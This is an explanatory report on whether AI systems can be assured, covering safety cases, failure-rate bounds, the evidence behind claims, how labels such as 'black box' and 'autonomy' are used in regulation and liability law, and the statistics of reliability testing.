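# Which commonly cited AI properties bear on whether a system can be assured

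## What it takes to assure a system

Assurance is confidence that a stated claim about a system is true, justified in a way that others can inspect. Regulators expect it before the public depends on an aircraft's flight controls, a nuclear reactor's shutdown system or a medical device, and engineers in those industries have long-standing methods for providing it. People often argue that these methods suit artificial intelligence (AI) poorly because AI systems are opaque, nondeterministic, emergent, adaptive, autonomous or unpredictable, or because they are "black boxes". Whether any one of these properties makes assurance harder depends on the claim and on the evidence that would support it. Both are easiest to see in ordinary devices without AI.

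### Claims, bounds and arguments

Improving a system is different from assuring it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) welcome recent work that makes AI more reliable, but add that it "does not amount to assurance", which needs a justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound. If a team halves the rate at which a camera system misses pedestrians, an outsider still does not know whether it misses one pedestrian in a hundred or one in a million, on which roads, or why anyone should believe the figure. A mediocre system can also be well assured, provided the claim is modest and the evidence supports it.

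The bound is usually a failure rate, which is how often a system departs from required behaviour per hour, per mile or per use. Regulators require catastrophic failures in airliners to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which implies a rate of roughly one failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). They also suggest that a rate of 10⁻³ calls for weak assurance, 10⁻⁶ for modest, 10⁻⁹ for strong and 10⁻¹² for exceptional. They tentatively propose the last for existential risks. They call these allocations speculative, since the right figure depends on how many systems are in service, how people use them and what harm a failure does. The scale spans nine orders of magnitude, and evidence that is ample at one end is close to worthless at the other, so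 nobody can judge whether a system is assurable until someone specifies the rate.

A claim must also state the conditions under which it holds. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". The conditions are narrower in civil aviation. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only in its role within a particular airplane.

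An argument has to connect the evidence to the claim. In the international standard on assurance (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2019), the essential concept is the support of claims through argument and evidence. Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, compare this to a trial. Jurors would have reasonable doubts if they heard only the prosecutor's argument, and they would struggle to connect a box of fingerprints and DNA results to the defendant if no one explained it. Engineers call the claim, argument and evidence together an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety.

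### A battery alarm, argued in full

An infusion pump delivers fluids, usually drugs, into a patient's circulation at a controlled rate. Since 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, has recommended (its guidance does not bind anyone) that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case for new and modified pumps. Weinstock and Goodenough had earlier worked out parts of one for an imaginary pump. Their treatment of the battery, which lets a patient walk about the ward with the pump unplugged, is small enough to set out here:

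- Claim: the pump is safe for use on patients. The argument goes hazard by hazard, and one hazard is that the patient receives too little of the drug.
  - Subclaim: the design adequately mitigates battery exhaustion, which would stop the pump.
    - Subclaim: a caregiver learns of the problem soon enough, but not too soon. This rests on three further subclaims.
      - Visible and audible alarms start at least 10 and at most 15 minutes before the battery runs out.
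      - Ten minutes is long enough for somebody to act in the expected clinical setting.
      - People in that setting will notice the alarm.

As evidence for the alarm's timing, Weinstock and Goodenough propose test results and an account of what could make those results misleading. Old batteries lose power faster than new ones, and heavier electrical loads drain them sooner, so the tests need to include batteries of different ages and a range of loads. They also propose a separate analysis showing that the algorithm for estimating remaining battery life is accurate enough, which makes the case stronger than tests alone would.

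The subclaims about the ten minutes and the noticeable alarm need evidence that no battery test provides, such as how far away the nurse is and what other machines are beeping in the room. The upper limit of 15 minutes also depends on human behavior, because staff may ignore an alarm that sounds too early.

One thing missing from the alarm subclaim is a failure rate. Read literally, it rules out even a single late alarm, ever, which is more than test results can establish. Elsewhere in the same case, Weinstock and Goodenough do use a rate: experience shows that caregivers' errors in programming the pump stay below some figure E, and the evidence is an error log that the chief nurse reviews at least monthly. (E has no value, the pump being imaginary.)

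Evidence can also agree with a claim and still be useless. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, insist that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation, and one of the measures they discuss makes this exact. With *c* for the claim and *e* for the evidence, the weight of the evidence is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)),

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The measure is near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. To see it work on the pump, take some invented numbers. Suppose the worry is that the alarm comes late on worn batteries, and that the maker tested only new ones. A clean set of results has probability 0.99 if the alarm is sound and perhaps 0.95 if it is not, so its weight is about 0.02. Put worn batteries into the tests, so that a faulty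 alarm would slip through only one time in ten, and the same clean results weigh about 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby do not, in most cases, want engineers to calculate such figures. They think that asking the question informally, with answers such as "low" or "high", does most of the good, partly because people who build a case for their own system tend to see support everywhere.

### Five kinds of evidence

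This report groups evidence into five kinds: analysis of the design, testing, mathematical proof, operating experience, and records of the system's development.

Analysis of the design means studying how a system works inside, by reading its code, running tools that examine the code without executing it, or tracing how a fault in one part could spread to another. One piece of reasoning can then cover situations that nobody has tried. In an example from the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer whose pump has a known bug, such as an off-by-one array index, should show that it checked every other array for the same error and identified every part of the software that interacts with the faulty code. Such analysis is possible only if people can follow the design. It gives confidence that few faults remain, which Bloomfield and Rushby must combine with testing to get a failure rate.

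Tests show what a system did on chosen inputs. They directly support a numerical failure rate if the inputs are a random sample from the operational profile (the probability distribution of the situations the system meets in use), the testers can reliably tell right outputs from wrong ones, and there are enough trials. At the failure rates aviation demands, the number of trials needed becomes unmanageable, so aircraft engineers also use tests to check requirements and to find code that the tests have not exercised. For the most critical aircraft software, according to Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, the tests must drive every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, to each of its possible outcomes. This can expose unintended behaviour, but it does not by itself produce a failure rate.

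A mathematical proof covers a whole set of inputs. For a component that computes *y* = *f*(*x*) on inputs from a domain *D*, Goodloe gives the general form of the claim to be proved: for every *x* in *D*, the property φ(*x*, *y*) holds. A sound proof rules out any exception within *D*, which no finite sample of a large domain can do. But someone has to write φ down first, and the proof does not show that φ is the property people need or that the inputs in service will stay inside *D*.

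Operating experience comes from logs, complaints and incident reports. It reflects real use, including uses the designers didn't anticipate, and the FDA draws on data from pumps already on the market when it judges whether the arguments in a safety case are valid. But this evidence arrives only after patients have been exposed to the risk. It also applies to future use only while conditions stay similar, and a software update or a different type of ward can change them. Weinstock and Goodenough add that a hazard's rarity in the past is only indirect evidence that the usual precautions control it.

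Records of how people built the system include reviews, version histories and traceability tables, which link each requirement to the part of the implementation that meets it. These records can establish that the software on sale is the software the engineers tested, and the test results are worthless unless that is established. But a careful process can still produce a bad design, so the records cannot establish that the product is safe. US regulators encountered this limit with pumps. *Insulin Pump Software Certification* describes how approval used to depend on guidance about process, which proved inadequate for many devices that rely on software.

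How much each kind of evidence must contribute depends on the failure rate claimed. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that for modest claims, operating experience and statistical testing can make a plausible case with only modest analysis. As the stakes rise, analysis, including proof, must provide most of the evidence, with testing in support. Where analysis is infeasible, they turn to the architecture, using a simpler, well-understood component to guard the one that engineers cannot analyse. The claim is then about the combination, and the guarded component may need only weak assurance of its own.

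### Verification, validation and the Overarching Properties

The pump can meet its specification and still be dangerous. A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to decide whether a given output is correct. Suppose the pump passes every battery test, and its alarm always starts twelve minutes before it stops. If the nearest nurse is fifteen minutes away, the pump will stop before the nurse arrives.

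Verification is the check that a system meets its specification. Validation is the check that the specification is the right one, so that a system that met it would be safe and useful in its setting. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate. Validation cannot be, because it compares the specification with the real world. The FDA asks pump makers to report on the two separately and to explain how each validation exercise simulates actual use.

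The worst problems seem to arise in validation. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby state that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a verification failure, even though the verification methods are mostly ordinary code review, static analysis and testing. They trace all software failures in such accidents to the requirements. This is a sweeping claim, and they illustrate it with one case, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The designers had not addressed the hazard of that sensor failing.

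A group that the FAA first convened in 2015 has tried to reduce approval decisions for aircraft equipment to three such checks, which it calls the Overarching Properties. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets them out, and they apply readily to the pump:

- Intent: the written record of what the product should do is "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior", that is, with what its stakeholders need, including what safety assessment and regulations call for. Does "10 to 15 minutes" capture what the ward asked for?
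- Correctness: the product does what the written record requires, under foreseeable operating conditions, abnormal ones included. Does the alarm sound in that window on a worn battery?
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the written record does not require has "no unacceptable impact". If the maker bought in a software library and uses a tenth of it, can the other nine tenths silence the alarm?

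A product can pass any one of these and fail another. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway describe a case study of a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft power supply. The assessors established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not show that the data were representative.

Intent is somewhat narrower than validation, because the proposal lets an applicant assume, without justification, that the stakeholders know enough to express what they need. If everyone on the ward wrongly believed that ten minutes was enough, the pump could pass. Holloway also acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient, and that the document is not official guidance. The working group first tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties. After case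 studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in that approach, the group turned to explicit arguments, which brings the proposal back to something very like an assurance case.

### Four questions for every label

The following sections apply the same four questions to each label. The questions are this reference's own method, and no standard or regulator prescribes them.

1. What does the label mean in this claim? People use one word for several properties, and the properties may call for different evidence.
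2. Which kind of evidence does it close off, and for what claim? The answer has to include the failure rate, since losing design analysis matters far more at 10⁻⁹ than at 10⁻³.
3. Do conventional systems that have won assurance share the property? If they do, the property cannot rule out assurance by itself, though it may have made the work harder or narrowed the claim.
4. If the system lacked the property, could anyone then obtain the evidence? If not, something else is in the way.

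"Complex" is a useful test case because people apply it to both pumps and AI. In a given claim, it may mean only that a pump comes in many configurations. That can make it impractical to test every one, but the FDA accepts tests on representative configurations if the maker explains how the results apply to the rest, and the design can still be analyzed. Regulators also approve airliner flight controls, which are complex too. If the maker reduced the pump to a single configuration, the alarm's timing would be easier to test, but the subclaim that ten minutes is long enough would be as hard to support as before, because the missing evidence is about nurses.

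## How the labels are used in policy and in assurance writing

Legislators, lobbyists and engineers use labels such as "complex" and "black box" to say which evidence is missing, but also to list what is new about AI, to define what a law covers, to decide who has to prove a defect, and to argue for or against regulation. A label that works well for one of these purposes can mislead when used for another.

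### What NIST counts as new

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. An appendix lists 14 risks that are "new or increased" compared with those of traditional software. NIST wrote the list for risk managers. The table sorts these risks by evidence, which NIST did not do, so the order differs.

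| NIST's item, shortened | Does it name an evidence problem? |
|---|---|
| Data may not represent the context of use, and the ground truth may not exist or be available | Yes. Tests may sample the wrong situations, and nobody may be able to mark the answers |
| Pre-trained models can add statistical uncertainty and problems of validity and reproducibility | Yes. Test results are less certain and harder to repeat |
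| Failure modes are harder to predict for emergent properties of large models | Yes. Analysis may miss hazards, and testers may not know what to look for |
| Testing standards are underdeveloped, and developers cannot document their practices to the usual standard | Yes, for testing and for development records |
| Regular testing is difficult, and so is deciding what to test | Yes, for testing |
| Nobody can predict or detect side effects beyond statistical measures | Yes. Only testing and operating experience remain |
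| Increased opacity, and concerns about reproducibility | If the claim needs analysis of the design, or if someone must repeat a result |
| Changes during training may alter performance | If the evidence predates the change |
| Datasets may go stale or lose their original context | If the test data come from them |
| Drift may mean more frequent maintenance | If conditions have moved since the tests |
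| AI depends on large and complex training data | No |
| AI systems are vast, some with trillions of "decision points" | No |
| Aggregating data increases the risk to privacy | No, this is a harm |
| Developing AI has computing and environmental costs | No, this is a cost |

The first row contains two serious obstacles that have no popular label. For a program that reads X-rays, for example, test results are a poor guide to how often it will err at a hospital whose patients differ from the people in the test data. If radiologists cannot agree on what a scan shows, nobody can count the program's errors at any hospital. Making the program's workings clear to everyone would not solve either problem.

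Opacity is probably the best-known complaint about AI, but it takes up only half of a six-word item in NIST's list, and NIST does not explain what opacity prevents anyone from showing. The item on testing standards is more about the engineering profession than about AI systems. Standards committees could close the gap in standards without anyone changing code, and some of it may have closed since 2023. The terms "autonomous", "nondeterministic" and "black box" do not appear in any of the 14 items.

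Shorter lists rely more heavily on such words. A table of AI risks on the website of ORNL, a US national laboratory, describes AI models in general as "dynamic, non-deterministic, and continuously evolving". A spam filter trained once and never updated is not evolving, and it can classify the same email the same way every time. The description fits only some AI systems, so an assessor would have to find out whether it fits the one being assessed.

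### Autonomy and adaptiveness in the AI Act

Two of the labels, autonomy and adaptiveness, help set the scope of the EU's 2024 AI Act. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates "with varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

The European Commission treats autonomy as a necessary part of the definition and adaptiveness as an optional one in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts. It calls the capability to infer the "key, indispensable condition" that separates AI from other software.

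The bar for autonomy is low. A program clears it if a person types something in and the program produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. Adaptiveness means learning while in use, after which the system may give a different result for the same input. (Someone who saw only the two results might call that nondeterminism, although the cause is a change in the system.)

The Act's definition therefore includes some systems that are easy to study and excludes some that act on their own. The European Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI. Developers encoded the knowledge of medical experts in these systems, so an assessor can read it, and the systems need not learn after installation. An infusion pump's battery alarm goes off without human intervention, but it would presumably fall outside the Act because people wrote all of its rules.

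The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system is meant to settle which systems the law applies to. It does not describe what AI systems have in common, and the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness" is not evidence that a particular product changes after approval. On safety, the Commission treats autonomy as a matter of degree and says the provider should consider how much a system does without people when deciding on human oversight.

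### Complexity and the burden of proof

In product liability law, complexity can decide which side loses when evidence is missing. Under the EU's 1985 rules, an injured person could claim compensation without proving the manufacturer was at fault, but had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The EU replaced those rules with a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. In its recitals (Council of the EU, 2024), legislators observe that injured people had trouble gathering evidence, especially given "increasing technical and scientific complexity".

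According to *The New Product Liability Directive*, from the legal publisher Chambers, a court will presume a defect, a causal link or both if, even after the disclosure of evidence, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the point and shows that the defect or the link is likely. The difficulty may arise in particular from technical or scientific complexity, but complexity alone is not enough for the presumption, and the manufacturer can rebut it. The claimant still bears the burden of proof in principle, as the law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Has the Revised Product Liability Directive reversed the burden of proof*.

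Complexity here is relative to the claimant. The directive's reasoning, quoted in the National Law Review, is that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person". A pump maker's engineers may be able to trace every line of their code while a patient's family cannot. The family could therefore meet the complexity condition in court even though analysing the design for assurance is entirely feasible.

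Courts had already eased the burden of proof in cases unrelated to AI. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling by the EU Court of Justice that pacemakers and implantable defibrillators could count as defective if they belonged to product groups with a significantly higher failure rate than normal, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. In 2017 the court allowed national courts to rely on "serious, specific and consistent" presumptions in vaccine cases, even without scientific consensus.

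Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and the 1985 rules continue to govern products placed on the market before then. A presumption of this kind decides a lawsuit about one injury and does not establish a failure rate. A manufacturer that loses under it may have had a sound safety case that this one product did not meet.

### The duty to give reasons

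The duty to tell people why a decision went against them is a separate legal duty that is easier to confuse with safety evidence. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. "Income insufficient for the amount requested" would be enough, if that was the reason.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar duty in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

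A lender can meet this duty with a system that nobody should trust. Suppose the lender scores applicants with a ten-line table of points for income, debts and years in the job. The lender can give exact reasons for each refusal, but if it drew up the table before a recession, it may now misjudge a large share of applicants.

Conversely, a lender can sometimes support a claim about an opaque system's errors. Suppose it switches to a neural network that nobody can follow, and for one year lends to a random sample of all applicants, whatever the network predicts. By counting how often the predictions turn out wrong, it can support a modest claim about the network's error rate, as long as similar people apply in a similar economy. But it still can't give a reason to the applicants it later refuses based on the network's predictions, so it may be entirely unable to meet its legal duty.

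### The claim that the black box was "resolved"

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz submitted *Written evidence on Large Language Models* to a House of Lords inquiry into these models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The firm wrote that advocates of safety rules often allude to the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It did not specify the advancements. It also warned that "overbearing regulations" could cause the West to lose its lead over China.

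The same claim went to President Biden in an open letter that November. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. (The order of the two documents is uncertain. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* puts the letter first, but UK Parliament closed the Lords inquiry to submissions on 5 September.)

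Researchers who study the insides of models rejected the claim at once. Neel Nanda, who leads that work at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. *Lies and deception* (2024), co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, quotes him calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, listed what they still did not know in January 2025, more than a year after the letter.

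Some of the claim's backers then admitted it was false. Carmack said he had signed the letter without proofreading it, called the statement "clearly incorrect" and added that the issue did not matter much to him. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to a US Senate forum, acknowledged when pressed that it was untrue. According to If Anyone Builds It, neither the firm nor any signatory is known to have corrected the record with either government. That source is an online supplement to a book warning of catastrophe from advanced AI, so it is not neutral, but Carmack's own words are hard to interpret more charitably.

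The origin of the idea is less clear. The post *EIS XIII* suggests that publicity about interpretability research, the effort to work out what happens inside models, helped produce it. A commenter objected that Anthropic's researchers had been clear that the problem was far from solved.

Even if the claim had been true, it would not have supported the firm's argument. The firm also said that the advances ensured "the integrity of open-source code models", but publishing a model lets outsiders inspect it without making it any easier to understand. There can also be good reasons to regulate a product that people fully understand. Engineers can read all the code in a conventional infusion pump, for example, and the FDA still recommends that its maker submit a safety case.

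The House of Lords committee cited the firm's evidence in support of a policy that favours innovation, but it still treated the black box as an unsolved problem. *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) lists "difficulties for interpreting black-box processes" alongside bias, invented answers and leaks of private data. Because of these problems, the committee found it unclear how quickly large language models should be used in critical national infrastructure, though it thought some improvement within three years highly likely.

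### The argument that established methods fail

People who write about assurance often use the labels to argue that the old methods no longer fit AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, give one of the fuller versions of this argument in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They contrast AI with the "deterministic, specification-driven systems" for which engineers first devised safety cases. In their account of aerospace, rail and nuclear power, engineers design to a precise specification, find hazards systematically, and can count on the same inputs producing the same outputs. A language model instead learns by predicting what comes next in a mass of text, and its developers discover afterwards what it can do.

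The phrase joins two properties, but a system can have one without the other. If a developer makes a chatbot fully deterministic, the same recorded conversation will always get the same reply, but there may still be no specification for deciding whether that reply is acceptable.

Lee and colleagues list six characteristics that strain the classical approach, and none of them depends on chance in the outputs:

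- Some behaviours come to light only in tests that resemble deployment, and nobody can yet explain them in terms of the model's components. This limits analysis of the design.
- There is often no stable ground truth. Assessors then compare the system with existing people or software ("no worse than baseline") that nobody ever formally certified.
- A supplier may update the model without telling the organisation that uses it, so that the evidence describes a version no longer in service.
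- Regulators and developers accept or reject systems by thresholds, for instance on computing power or capability scores, and these may be incomplete or overlap.
- Capabilities can emerge that no requirement mentions, which breaks traceability.
- Behaviour depends on prompts, tools and users' routines, so tests of the model alone cannot settle a claim about the whole system.

Some of these properties have more to do with how people buy and manage AI than with how it works. If a supplier replaced an infusion pump's software without notice, the pump's safety case would no longer hold either, and a contract that fixes the version would solve the problem for both pumps and language models. Regulators choose their own thresholds. Aviation software also depends on the surrounding system, and the FAA considers it only as part of a particular airplane. The missing ground truth and the unlisted capabilities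 are harder to dismiss as matters of purchasing or management, because nobody knows how to write the specification that a contract would have to supply.

Lee and colleagues grant that traditional safety cases already handle probabilities, human operators and gradual change in service, and they write that AI systems "are not unique because they are uncertain". The safety case for the imaginary infusion pump, for example, had to allow for caregivers' programming errors and for whether anyone would notice an alarm. In their view, AI changes where the uncertainty lies and when it appears. They do not conclude that AI is beyond assurance. They derive reusable templates for safety cases from a review of 112 studies and try them out on a system that evaluates government tenders.

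### The same word for opposite conclusions

When a label stands for several claims, people can use the same word and mean different things. Under the AI Act, "autonomy" covers a program that answers a typed question, while in ordinary speech it means something like a car with no driver. Even a single regulator can use a label inconsistently. The FAA, for example, has made conflicting statements on determinism.

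Of these labels, "black box" varies most in meaning. The Lords committee used it to mean that people cannot always trace how a model gets from a particular input to a particular output, which is opacity in the sense defined here. Campaigners for open models used it to describe restricted access. Their *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), addressed to a US government agency, cites a paper by Stephen Casper and others on why "black-box access" is too little for a rigorous audit. In that phrase, "black-box" means that the developer does not let the auditor examine the model's internals. An auditor who can examine them can attack the model harder and interpret it more thoroughly.

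The campaigners and Andreessen Horowitz therefore both favoured open models, but argued from opposite premises. The campaigners argued that black boxes are a problem and that openness helps to remedy it, while the firm argued that the problem no longer existed. They meant different things by "black box", so both premises could have been true, but the firm's was false.

In *Governance of AI* (2024), a House of Commons committee called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge that AI poses, because the reasoning behind a recommendation "may be strictly unknowable" and public policy depends on being able to check reasons. But the committee added that such a model's predictive power may still be very strong, so opponents of regulation could quote the report as readily as supporters could. People can measure predictive power without knowing a model's reasons, provided they can tell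 when a prediction was right.

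## How much testing can show without looking inside

Testing a system from outside means giving it inputs, checking the outputs and counting the mistakes. The arithmetic is the same for an infusion pump, an autopilot and a neural network, and whether testing alone is enough depends on the claimed failure rate. It can support a claim of one failure in a thousand uses, but it cannot feasibly support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

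### The 3/p rule

Suppose a system fails on any one use with probability *p*, independently of every other use. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assessor who wants to rule out a failure rate of *p* can run so many tests that a system that bad would almost certainly have failed at least once. By convention "almost certainly" means 95% of the time, so the number of tests must satisfy

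(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

(The 3 is there because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small.)

An assessor can test how often a system fails without examining how it works inside. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes 2,995 tests, all of them passed. If the software answers in five seconds, those tests can be finished in an afternoon. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million tests, again with no failures.

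The calculation above shows that a system with failure rate *p* would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not show that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being better than *p*. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, a 2019 paper on self-driving cars, warns that two notions of confidence in common use have "radically different meanings". If one of 100 systems never fails and the other 99 fail once in 1,000 uses, the good one and about five of the bad ones will pass 2,995 tests each, so roughly five out of six systems that pass are bad. To work out from the test results how likely a particular system is to be good, the assessor also needs an estimate, made before the tests, of how likely it was to be good.

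Testing can continue after a failure. In this simple model, one failure raises the number of tests required from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, so Bloomfield and Rushby overstate the number when they call it "astronomical". But developers usually want to fix the fault, and the repaired system is a new one. Its count starts again from zero unless someone can show that the repair did no harm.

### Which tests count

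A given program is either right or wrong on a given input, and it doesn't wear out, so it may seem odd to give it a failure rate at all. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that the chance comes from the surroundings. The world supplies inputs in an unpredictable order, and now and then one of them hits a fault. (If the outputs also vary at random, *p* simply covers both sources of chance.)

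The failure rate therefore applies to a program in a particular use, and the tests have to be a random sample from the operational profile of that use. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, can uncover serious faults, but its results can't be used in the formula because the attackers don't choose inputs at the rates they occur in ordinary use. Tests sampled from the wrong profile can't be used either, so a million passed tests on dry roads don't establish a failure rate on ice.

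A person or program also has to mark each result correctly, and this gets harder as the claim gets stronger. For a claim of one failure in a million, a marker that wrongly rejects one good answer in 100,000 will raise about 30 false alarms during the run. A marker that makes the same mistakes as the system is worse, because it will pass those wrong answers however long the tests go on.

The assumption that tests are independent can also fail. A thousand miles driven on one road in one afternoon may be much weaker evidence than a thousand miles driven at scattered times and places. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out what an assessor can conclude when tests may be correlated. It finds that more failures require more testing, and that consecutive failures require more still.

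Finally, test results predict future behavior only if the future resembles the past. A program that crashes when a counter fills up after 300 days will pass any number of one-day tests. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that validating this assumption requires analyzing all the software and the test equipment to show that nothing builds up over time. So even testing from outside depends on someone having examined the system's internals, though a limited examination may be enough to support a modest claim.

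### Where the numbers run out

The limits of such testing have been familiar to safety engineers for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer can predict after watching a program run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. If the observer brings no other information, the probability of a further *t* hours without failure is

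*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, then, a system has a 50% chance of running another thousand without failure. Reaching the same probability for a billion hours requires first observing a billion hours without failure. Bloomfield and Rushby convert this to about 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running continuously.

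Other authors give different figures for what looks like the same problem, mostly because they ask for slightly different things:

| Calculation | Failure rate in the claim | What the testing must achieve | Time with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Littlewood and Strigini's formula | 10⁻⁹ per hour | Even odds of a billion more hours without failure | about 115,000 years |
| The 3/*p* rule | 10⁻⁹ per hour | A system that bad would have failed with 95% probability | about 340,000 years |
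| Butler and Finelli | 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission | Long enough to expect one failure | about 1.14 million years |

Reliability grows as developers fix the faults that testing reveals, but more and more slowly, because the faults people find first are the ones that show up often. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that by the 40th failure the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure achieved, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one experimental program and estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

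Slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a day in service and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, by Butler and Finelli's calculation they need 1.3 years to test for the same target of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. At one input a month, they need 16 days. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate saves its makers no time. The figures for slow systems are also optimistic, since checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

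All of these results concern ordinary software, written by people to a specification. Littlewood and Strigini had aircraft, urban trains and reactor shutdown systems in mind, and their argument does not involve neural networks. The same bound applies to a system whose every line an engineer can read, if the only evidence is that it has not failed yet. The 115,000 years therefore does not show a defect specific to AI.

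Regulators approved such software anyway. When Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on digital flight controls, the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not establish everything about the software "to a fully verifiable level", according to *Design for Validation*. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) notes that aircraft of the A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by 2014.

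*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, recommends statistical testing while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. If standards leave out reliability figures for that reason, developers who only follow the standards may miss chances to reduce risk.

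### What prior confidence adds

The even bet on another *t*₀ hours assumes that the observer knows nothing else. Aircraft assessors know more by the time testing starts, because they have studied the design and construction. Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI) is a way to account for that knowledge without overstating it.

Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing begins. Hardly anyone can justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as "I am 95% confident that this software has no dangerous faults". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes, CBI uses the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

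The version for fault-free software is short enough to follow by hand. Rushby and colleagues write *p*ₙ for the probability that the software has no faults, and *q* for the chance that it fails on a given use if it does have some. The probability of surviving *n* uses is then

*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*ₙ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but the first stays the same because software with no faults never fails. If the software has already survived *r* uses, the assessor divides the probability of surviving all uses, past and future, by the probability of surviving the first *r*, and chooses the value of *q* that gives the lowest result.

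The table gives the results for a system that has run for *n* hours without failure. The middle column uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no other information, and the last column uses the worst-case calculation with *p*ₙ = 0.95.

| Period ahead | Chance of a failure, no prior information | Worst-case chance of a failure, 95% confident of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| *n*/10 hours | 9% | 0.2% |
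| *n* hours | 50% | 1.3% |
| 10*n* hours | 91% | 3.6% |
| Without limit | 100% | 5% |

This is what Bloomfield and Rushby mean when they say that *n* good hours support about *n* more by themselves, but about 10*n* more when the assessor starts with 95% confidence. The figures in the last column depend mostly on the prior. Without testing, the worst case would be 5% for any period, and the tests greatly reduce it only for periods that are short compared with the experience so far.

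The result therefore depends on where the 95% comes from. A developer's track record is a weak source. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in *n* projects out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 95% would take 18 straight successes, where success means that the product really was ultra-reliable, which testing cannot establish. They concluded that a good process plus a long failure-free test would be better than either alone, but not dramatically so.

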